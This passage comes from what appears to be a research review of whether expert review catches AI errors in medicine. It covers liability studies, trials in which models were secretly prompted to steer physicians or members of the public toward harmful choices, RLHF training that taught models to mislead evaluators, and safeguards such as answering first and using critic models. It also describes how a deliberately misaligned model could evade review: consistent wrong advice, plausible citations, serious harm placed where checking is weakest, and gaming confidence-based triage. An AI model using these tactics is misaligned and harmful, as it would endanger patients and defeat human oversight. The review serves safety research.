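Experiments also leave out what can happen to professionals who override a system and turn out to be wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research that used mock juries to study this in malpractice cases. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when an AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and 78.7% of the time when it had flagged a missed lung cancer. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

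The AI was right in both of these cases. A radiologist is unlikely to be sued for correctly dismissing a false alarm, so a doctor worried about liability may see only risk in overriding an AI's positive finding. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, is concerned that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. But if jurors blame radiologists less for a cancer that the software also missed, radiologists may have less legal reason to search carefully where the software has marked nothing.

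Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Bettelheim also reports that double-checking the AI's results could reduce doctors' legal risk, if they can find the time. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

Employers can also discourage workers from disagreeing with the AI. Melissa Beebe could have faced discipline for wrongly overriding a sepsis alert, and Penda compared clinicians by how many alerts they left unresolved. But workers sometimes disagree anyway. The hotline workers in Allegheny County left a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated, even though each of those decisions needed a supervisor's approval.

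## Do experts notice an assistant that steers them on purpose?

When researchers secretly told an AI model to steer 225 physicians towards harmful decisions, the physicians chose the harmful option about half the time, and only two suspected it was steering them. The trial, described below, doesn't show how likely a model is to develop the aim of misleading experts by itself.

### How steering differs from ordinary error

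A model that steers its user on purpose can avoid the absurd or easily refuted errors that models sometimes make by accident. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were right at first resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when no source seemed to support it, but only 35% when one did. Physicians might therefore catch a smaller share of wrong answers from a model that gave them only when it had a plausible citation, even if the model were no more persuasive.

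An assistant that steers experts on purpose can also keep its wrong advice consistent from one decision to the next. Suppose an assistant wrongly blames a patient's drowsiness on a sedative. If the error was accidental, its later advice may assume a different cause, and the contradiction could alert the physician. An assistant that is steering the physician can instead make its later advice fit the first error, so that each wrong step makes the next one look reasonable.

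Unlike a printed ECG interpretation, a conversational model can also answer objections. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared conversations with a language model to a bare statement of which answer the model considered correct. The conversations were substantially more persuasive, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

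Deliberate steering can be easier to notice than random error because repeated pushes towards the same end form a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues noted that users can learn to spot mistakes that follow a pattern.

### Physicians and an adversarial model

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with an AI assistant's help.

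Every physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. The "aligned" version steered them towards options that experts agreed were correct, and the "adversarial" version towards options that experts agreed were harmful. The table covers 2,485 targeted decisions, about 11 per physician. Its third row follows from the first two.

| | Aligned | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
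| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51).

The physicians avoided the harmful option in 51% of the adversarial decisions, about as often as the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment rejected wrong recommendations. Steering was therefore not obviously more effective per decision than a plain wrong answer, but the tasks were too different for a close comparison, and the steered physicians were working in their own field. Half of the time when they avoided the harmful option, they also missed the correct one.

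Steering is more dangerous than those similar rates suggest. Many accidental errors do little damage, but every decision the adversarial model steered physicians toward in this trial was chosen to be harmful. The model also had several chances to steer each physician, and 84% of physicians made at least one harmful decision.

The other 35 physicians made no harmful decisions, which is more than chance would predict. If each physician faced five or six adversarial decisions, each with an independent 49% chance of harm, only about six of the 225 would have avoided harm altogether. Some physicians may be much better than others at resisting steering, or decisions within a case may have depended on each other, so that a physician who rejected the first bad suggestion was less likely to make a harmful decision later.

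Clinical experience gave no clear protection, though the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Since all the participants knew the field, the result is little evidence of how novices would compare.

### What a group without AI would add

Like the trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, this trial compared good advice with bad advice, so it can't show exactly how much harm the bad advice did. Suppose the physicians would have made 70% of these decisions correctly without AI. Then the adversarial model lowered their accuracy by 45 percentage points and the aligned model raised it by 13. In the terms used earlier, k would be 0.70 and h about 0.36. If they would have made only half the decisions correctly without AI, k and h would both be about 0.5, and the aligned model's help would account for more of the gap.

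The figures for harmful decisions are easier to interpret. Specialists steered by the adversarial model chose the harmful option in 49% of cases, and it is hard to believe they would have chosen it as often working alone. Even if they had chosen it 15% of the time on their own, steering would have added 34 percentage points. A comparison group without AI would make the estimate more precise, but it probably wouldn't change the conclusion that the adversarial model did great harm.

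### What the physicians noticed

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 did report something unusual, so noticing a problem did not reliably prevent a harmful decision. They may have noticed only after making the decision, or seen one odd answer and trusted the rest. Interpreting these reports also requires knowing how many physicians found something unusual about the aligned model.

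Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation, which is a bad sign for any safety scheme that pools clinicians' reports. Physicians know that language models make mistakes, and they have no obvious reason to think that a clinical assistant would harm a patient on purpose, so each wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake unless somebody compares it with the others.

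The physicians had also used the aligned version of the same model, so they could compare the adversarial version with it. A clinician whose only assistant was misaligned would not have that advantage. A model that rarely steered would probably be even harder to notice than one that steered at every targeted decision, though it would also do less damage.

### How far the trial applies to hospitals

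Barrit and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise and decision-making authority aren't enough to make conversational AI safe. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, accepts this but notes that the researchers used simulated cases and intentional steering. Yesil sees the trial as evidence that conversational AI can subvert physicians' judgement, not that the tools now in everyday use are malicious.

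Physicians in the simulation also lacked some of their usual defences. At a bedside, they can look at the patient, as Adam Hart did, and see whether a treatment is working. A model that has only the patient's notes can't easily predict what the physician will find in the room.

Participants also decided without colleagues, whereas in an intensive care unit nurses, pharmacists and other doctors may question a dangerous order. However, in the physical simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, an experimenter playing the bedside nurse influenced a few of the 38 intensive care physicians to accept unsafe AI recommendations. A colleague who has read the same advice or trusts the same system may not provide an independent check.

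It is unclear whether physicians would be more careful with real patients. The stakes would be higher, but the physicians would have less time and might already have received months of good advice from the assistant.

### Hidden objectives and the public

An experiment with members of the public suggests that a model can steer people without any special skill in manipulation. For *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 233 people. Each considered three hypothetical decisions, which were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser.

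The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three advisers. The first tried to help the user. The second had a hidden objective that rewarded it for moving the user to a worse option. The third had the same objective and a set of established psychological tactics.

The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version reports that the two misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Adding the psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

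The next table, from the 2025 version, shows what participants thought of the advisers. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, so the last two columns count people who mentioned them unprompted.

| Adviser | Helpful, financial | Helpful, emotional | Ulterior motive, financial | Ulterior motive, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.1% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
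| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

In the financial scenarios, the tactics seem to have made people more suspicious without making the adviser much more effective. But the groups were small, and 13.2% and 28.9% are only about five and eleven people, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a model that pursues its aim without obvious sales techniques may be harder to detect than one that uses them.

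Members of the public mentioned ulterior motives more often than the physicians reported being steered. This could be because shoppers know that advisers may want to sell them something. The two measures also aren't equivalent, because suspecting an adviser's motives is easier than recognising systematic manipulation.

Azra Bihorac, who publishes Nonalgorithmic, notes that the experiment did not test clinicians treating patients, but asks what a health system learns when its clinicians say they are satisfied with a model. More than three-quarters of participants called the misaligned advisers helpful, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to find a misaligned model.

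People can also be unaware of influence that involves no argument. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes a study of more than 2,500 people in which biased writing suggestions moved participants' opinions on issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Participants did not notice the influence, and warning them about the bias beforehand did not prevent it. These issues have no agreed right answer, so the result may not carry over to a physician who knows the correct treatment.

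### When people learn that an adviser is bad

Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people can recognise a consistently bad adviser if someone tells them the right answers. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

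When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so participants had little knowledge with which to judge the model. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recognised a bad human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. Experts might be expected to recognise a bad adviser on their own subject too, so it is more striking that so few of the neurocritical care physicians suspected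 anything.

In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians failed to recognize that an AI label was false even after 60 outcomes, each shown immediately. Physicians rarely get feedback this clear.

A good record can also make a later deception easier. In the first of these experiments, some models gave four correct answers and then argued for a false one. They were still clearly persuasive, although only 24 people saw this sequence and the last question was the one each person had felt least sure about. A model that is usually right and only occasionally steers people would benefit from the same kind of trust, and feedback on its ordinary answers would strengthen that trust.

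### Misleading answers that arise in training

All the misleading conversational advisers described so far followed researchers' instructions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and its model also followed instructions. Google DeepMind (2026), whose researchers led the work, says they explicitly prompted the model to manipulate people to simulate misuse.

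A model could also learn to mislead people without anyone telling it to. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this training can favour such answers over correct ones that look less convincing.

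Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run tests on it.

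The table gives the evaluators' catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they did not approve. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, scores based on judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Passage questions, scores based on general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
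| Programs, scores based on passing two easy tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The evaluators spent about as much time on each output as before, so they had not become lazier. The models now invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

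Training had favoured whatever got past the evaluators, so these models' errors were not random. The models had no hidden aim in the sense that the adversarial model did, but their errors had much the same effect on a reviewer as deliberate ones.

The result is less secure than it first appeared. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, examined the code and found serious flaws in the training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, received none of the passage. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its score mainly by sounding convincing.

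When the critics fixed these problems and used a newer model, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They tested only the version with general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies cut texts short in training, and that they themselves withheld the passage because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because a busy reviewer may well be unable to check an answer against its source. But the experiment now supports only the narrower claim that RLHF can make models misleading when the judge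 can't tell whether an answer is true, not that ordinary RLHF does so. The critics accept the general risk, and say that training on users' own feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in products.

The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about every result from models instructed to mislead. An automated detector that reads a model's internal activity was nearly perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. Human reviewers may likewise respond differently to a model whose misleading behaviour arose in training, but none of the studies described here tested that with physicians.

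Later work has looked at other ways training can produce such behaviour. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) build on the finding that training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, can make it behave badly in many others. They argue that dishonesty can emerge in the same way, without anyone intending it.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how human raters can train a model to steer users. In RLHF, raters usually compare answers the model wrote, and their choices record which answer is better but not why. Suppose two drugs are equally good, but the model's answers are clearer and more thorough when they favour one of them. An expert who rightly picks the better answer each time will also train the model to favour that drug.

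## Which measures help experts catch more errors?

Several measures help people catch more of an AI's errors, but researchers have tested most of them only on lay people, and even the successful ones leave many errors uncaught. Most of these measures are meant to raise h, the chance that experts stick to a right answer when the AI disagrees. Experts who don't know the answer need help finding it, such as better evidence or an independent second opinion, which would raise k.

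### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people reason about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, and rules that a physician must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

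Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying AI advice with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient when the AI was wrong.

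| | Right ingredient | AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | | |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |

With k at 0.49, forcing raised h from about 0.16 to 0.55. This was a large improvement, but people still did much worse than those without AI. The effects of the three kinds of forcing did not differ measurably, so a simple delay may work about as well as making people answer first.

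Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67%. If those effects held at other error rates, forcing would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more harmful than the ones it causes.

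On questions the AI got wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. A hospital that chose a design based on staff preference might therefore choose a less safe one.

### Physicians who answer first

The evidence that answering first protects experts is less direct. The German dermatologists and the physicians using CORA, who answered before seeing the advice, had a higher h than the mammogram readers and medical students who saw the software's output from the start. But the tasks differed in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

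*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers, gave them to the AI with the case, and could then revise them.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who answered first had scored 75% before seeing the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first added about a minute and a half to cases that otherwise took ten and a half minutes.

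The researchers planted no errors, so this doesn't show that answering first fails to help physicians catch them. The AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians who kept their first answers would often have rejected better ones. After consulting the AI, the physicians who had answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Those 12 cases suggest that answering first did not prevent all harmful changes, but nobody can calculate a catch rate without knowing how often physicians resisted wrong advice.

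### Keeping both opinions independent

In the group of physicians who answered first, the AI received their answers and often repeated them, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not.

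Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's reasoning affects a model's analysis, using simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's reasoning. In one condition, that reasoning included the right diagnosis. In another, it left the diagnosis out and recommended steps an inexperienced clinician might take, some of them dangerous.

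When the clinician's reasoning was good, the share of runs in which a model listed the right diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though much of this gain may have come from models copying the clinician. Misleading reasoning lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and no measurable drop for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal recommendations in at least one of 20 runs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

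The researchers also had a simulated clinician argue with each model. GPT-4o always switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one when the clinician argued for it, but it also switched from the right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed a wrong diagnosis only 26% to 28% of the time and a right one 6% to 7% of the time. A model that rarely gives in is a better check on its user than one that gives in easily, but it benefits less from the user's knowledge.

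Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure restored most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models tested, and kept the benefit of good reasoning. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps.

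For models that easily conform to the user's opinion, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's opinion before sharing one's own. A physician can do this and still answer first by writing down an answer where the model can't see it, giving the model only the facts of the case, and then comparing the two answers. Keeping the answers completely independent is harder in clinical practice, because the notes given to the model may already contain the clinician's suspected diagnosis and reflect which questions the clinician thought to ask.

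### Showing evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also find the relevant evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on fact-checking. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported the sentence being checked, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different parts of this output to separate groups of about 70 people each, recruited online and not chosen for fact-checking skill.

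The main results cover the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. Seeing only the search results and quotations helped people when the AI's verdict was right. They were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, it made them significantly less accurate than raters without help. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also hurt accuracy. The raters had read several warnings that the AI's information could be misleading.

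Withholding the verdict prevented over-reliance, but it did not clearly help people catch more errors than they would have caught alone, and it may not help experts much. By a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and unaided accuracy over the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and the full display with verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Specialists may resemble these practised raters more than the beginners. Medical evidence is also harder to judge than most web quotations, as shown by the physicians who accepted CORA's seemingly supportive sources.

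### Dividing cases by confidence

The same study tested using people's votes for the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident and the AI's verdicts for the rest. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right about 87.7% of the time and people's majority votes about 80.6%. On the 280 sentences, though, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Combining the votes and verdicts this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

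People had to check only 15% of the sentences, although several people rated each one. With the evidence in front of them, individuals judged 75% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, while the majority vote was correct for 85%. An expert reviewing alone doesn't get this gain from combining votes.

Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that nobody had checked. The AI made about 236 errors, about 111 in low-confidence sentences and 125 in the others, which went unchecked. The best arrangement left about 168 errors, so the unchecked ones made up roughly three-quarters of them. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

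A hospital that divided cases this way would also need to send reviewers a random sample of the confident answers to find out how often those answers were wrong.

### Warnings and training

A warning is the quickest measure to use because it takes only a few seconds to read. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on students and other lay people who sorted fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of which had the same mix of colours. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten.

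| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 29% | |
| 1: told that 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 29% | |
| 2: told that AI can be biased and make errors | About 17% | About 30% | |
| 3: same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but made no measurable difference in the third, which used the same task and wording, so the average effect is probably smaller than the one measured in the second experiment. Vicente and Matute recommend telling people the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between 13% and 20% in the first experiment could be due to chance.

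People followed the AI even though they did not think it was perfect. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used it said they noticed errors. In the first experiment, people who received no information about the AI's reliability estimated its error rate more accurately than the others, yet followed its wrong advice most often.

Warnings have had mixed results in other studies too. The medical students who missed unsafe drugs in the prescribing experiment had also received a warning. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people who read a warning about bias became less willing to trust a fair model.

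People have to remember such warnings for longer when they learn them in training, and the trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse with flawed advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on clinical diagnosis in which forcing functions, which act at the moment of decision, improved accuracy more than teaching people about common reasoning errors. Training may work better when it covers one system's particular failures. The double-reading study of mammograms included such training but did not isolate its effect.

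### A second AI as critic

A second AI can check the first one's advice and flag the parts a reviewer should examine. The best test of this with physicians is the follow-up trial from Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Three language models from different families rated the accuracy of each ChatGPT recommendation, and physicians saw the average as a number and a traffic light. They also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. Together, these cues produced the 7.6-point gain mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

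That average covers three cases with errors and three without. If the whole improvement came from the cases with errors, it was a substantial gain of about 15 points on each. But a green light could also have led physicians to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The published summary doesn't separate these two effects, and it doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the information about ChatGPT's general accuracy.

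Critics also raise false alarms. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 20 of 1,000 answers, and the critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It flags 16 wrong answers and 49 right ones, so about three-quarters of its flags are false. Physicians may learn to dismiss the flags, as they often do with drug alerts. The critic also leaves four wrong answers unflagged, and physicians might be less likely to catch these than if there had been no critic. Unmarked films seem to have had this effect on mammogram readers.

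In another version, Jain and colleagues showed one group two AI analyses, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. The display contained twice as much text as any other, so people may have ignored it, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Jain and colleagues also cite research on CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

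### Planted test errors

Airport X-ray systems sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and then show the screener whether they caught it. Hospitals could similarly add known errors to a small share of AI drafts. This would give reviewers a reason to keep looking, as well as immediate feedback, which they rarely get on real errors.

The main evidence for planting errors comes from simulated baggage screening by Wolfe and colleagues, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people miss fewer targets. Applying this result to physicians is an extrapolation. More suspicious physicians might reject more good advice, and planted errors may not help them recognise mistakes they lack the knowledge to see.

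Planted errors would also let a hospital measure how well review works, even if they did not improve it. Suppose an assistant makes ten errors in 1,000 drafts and the hospital adds 50 drafts with planted errors. Reviewers would then see an error about once in 18 drafts instead of once in 100, with 5% more drafts to review. The hospital would need 400 errors to estimate the catch rate reasonably precisely. It could plant that many, and know where they were, over about 8,000 ordinary drafts, instead of waiting about 40,000 drafts for the assistant to make them.

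The measured rate would apply only to errors like the planted ones. A hospital that planted misspelt drug names would learn little about whether its physicians notice a missing diagnosis. The hospital would also need a reliable way to remove any planted error that a reviewer missed, before the draft reached a patient. Removing errors is easier with written drafts than with advice a physician might act on immediately.

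### If the model steers on purpose

All these tests used accidental or planted errors, so we have to infer from how the measures work how well they would perform against a model that steers its users.

Dividing cases by confidence is the measure that depends most on the AI's mistakes being unintentional. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their AI 50 times and counting how often it gave the same verdict. A model that steadily pushed one wrong answer would give the same verdict almost every time, so its advice would be rated highly confident and nobody would check it. Keeping only the recommendations that appear in most runs has the same weakness, because it removes occasional errors and leaves consistent ones.

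Showing experts the evidence without the model's verdict offers some protection against wrong advice if the model can't choose the evidence. Exact quotations prevent a model from inventing a source, but it could still leave out a study with evidence against the treatment it would recommend. A separate search tool, or a fixed set of guidelines that the reviewer searches directly, would make such omissions harder.

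An AI critic helps only if it doesn't share the first model's aim. A copy of the first model might approve its wrong advice, and Jain and colleagues warn that AI systems used as raters could themselves sabotage the process. Models from different developers are safer, though they may have learned similar habits from similar data. Even a critic that doesn't share that aim could approve advice that is defensible in each case but always favours the same drug.

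Warning people to expect mistakes is unlikely to do much, because people in the tissue experiments followed the AI even though most had noticed errors. Whenever the AI erred, it made the same kind of error, as a steering model might. Some of its effect also remained after the researchers switched it off in the third experiment. People who had used the AI without a warning then misclassified 24% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it.

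Answering before seeing the advice should still help physicians who know the right answer, whatever the reason the advice is wrong. It also records how the advice changed their decisions. A hospital could compare first and final answers across many physicians and look for changes that repeatedly lead to the same drug or the same omission. Almost none of the neurocritical care physicians recognised that a model was steering them, but each saw only a handful of cases, and a pattern might be obvious in the records of two hundred physicians. A repeated change would not prove that the model was misaligned, because good advice can also correct a common mistake, so someone would still have to check whether the new answers were better.

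## How much harm would expert review stop if a model were subtly misaligned?

Expert review might stop about half of the harm that a subtly misaligned model's advice would otherwise cause, if the trial with neurocritical care physicians is a good guide. In that trial, physicians who were steered toward a harmful option avoided it in 51% of decisions. Review would stop less harm if the model put its worst advice where experts check least. Experts also do some harm when they overrule good advice.

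### When review lowers the error rate

As before, let e be the share of advice that is wrong and c the catch rate. Let f be the false override rate, the share of right advice that the expert rejects. Suppose for now that every decision has two options, so overruling the advice always turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Then:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

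The first term covers the errors the expert misses, and the second covers the errors the expert adds. Without review the error rate would be e, so review lowers it only if:

f < e × c ÷ (1 − e)

The table shows the highest false override rate at which review still breaks even.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Expert catches 50% | Expert catches 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
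| 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The more accurate an assistant is, the smaller the share of its good advice reviewers can overrule if review is to improve decisions. The nurses and physicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues rejected 50% of wrong recommendations and 16.5% of right ones. By this formula, such reviewers would make decisions less accurate whenever the assistant was wrong less than about a quarter of the time, because they would reject more right recommendations than wrong ones.

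Most medical decisions have more than two options, so the formula can misstate the benefit of review. A physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis may settle on another wrong one, as often happened in the neurocritical care trial, and the formula then overstates the benefit. It understates the benefit when a physician overrules good advice but chooses a treatment that works just as well.

### Weighing errors by harm

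The formula counts every error equally, whereas a misaligned model might rarely be wrong and do great damage when it is. Let m be how many times worse it is to follow a piece of wrong advice than to overrule a piece of good advice. Review then reduces total harm if:

f < m × e × c ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose a misaligned model gives 1,000 pieces of advice. Ten would do serious harm and the rest are right. Overruling a piece of good advice causes one unit of harm, and following a piece of harmful advice causes 100. Suppose also that an expert reviewer catches half of the harmful advice and overrules 10% of the good advice.

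| | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice followed | 10 | 5 |
| Good advice overruled | 0 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 599 |

Expert review cuts the harm by 40%, even though it makes more than nine in 100 decisions worse. At these rates, review is worthwhile if following harmful advice is at least 20 times as bad as overruling good advice.

In practice nobody would know whether the model was misaligned. If it was aligned and never wrong, review would prevent no harm and add about 100 units. Since review removes about 400 units when the model is misaligned, it reduces expected harm if the chance of misalignment is above 20%. If each piece of harmful advice caused 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, that threshold would fall to 0.2%. Real assistants also make accidental mistakes, and catching some of those makes review worthwhile at even lower probabilities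 of misalignment.

A hospital could easily get this calculation wrong, because the drawbacks of review are easier to see than its benefits. An audit of the invented model would find 99 cases in which physicians had rejected good advice and five in which they had rejected bad advice. Unless someone recognised that the model had given the bad advice deliberately, and how much harm it would have done, review would seem to do more harm than good.

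### Harm placed where checking is weakest

A single catch rate also hides which errors the expert catches. The next example has 50 wrong answers, ten of them serious.

| | Number | Harm each | Share caught | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | 40 | 1 | 75% | 30 of 40 |
| Serious errors | 10 | 20 | 25% | 50 of 200 |
| All errors | 50 | | 65% | 80 of 240 |

These reviewers catch 65% of the errors but stop only a third of the harm, because the errors they miss are more harmful on average. Accidental errors can follow this pattern too. For example, the drafted reply that left out a child's diabetic ketoacidosis was both dangerous and hard to catch. A misaligned model could produce the pattern on purpose. The earlier experiments suggest that it would get past reviewers most often with omissions and with wrong answers that a genuine source seems to support.

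In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for very capable AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes from misalignment. A system makes a mistake when it causes harm without realising that it will, and is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They define "knowingly" broadly. One of their examples of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong but that hold up under human scrutiny. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to handle AI mistakes much as it handles human ones, because mistakes involve no adversary.

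### Errors that expert and model share

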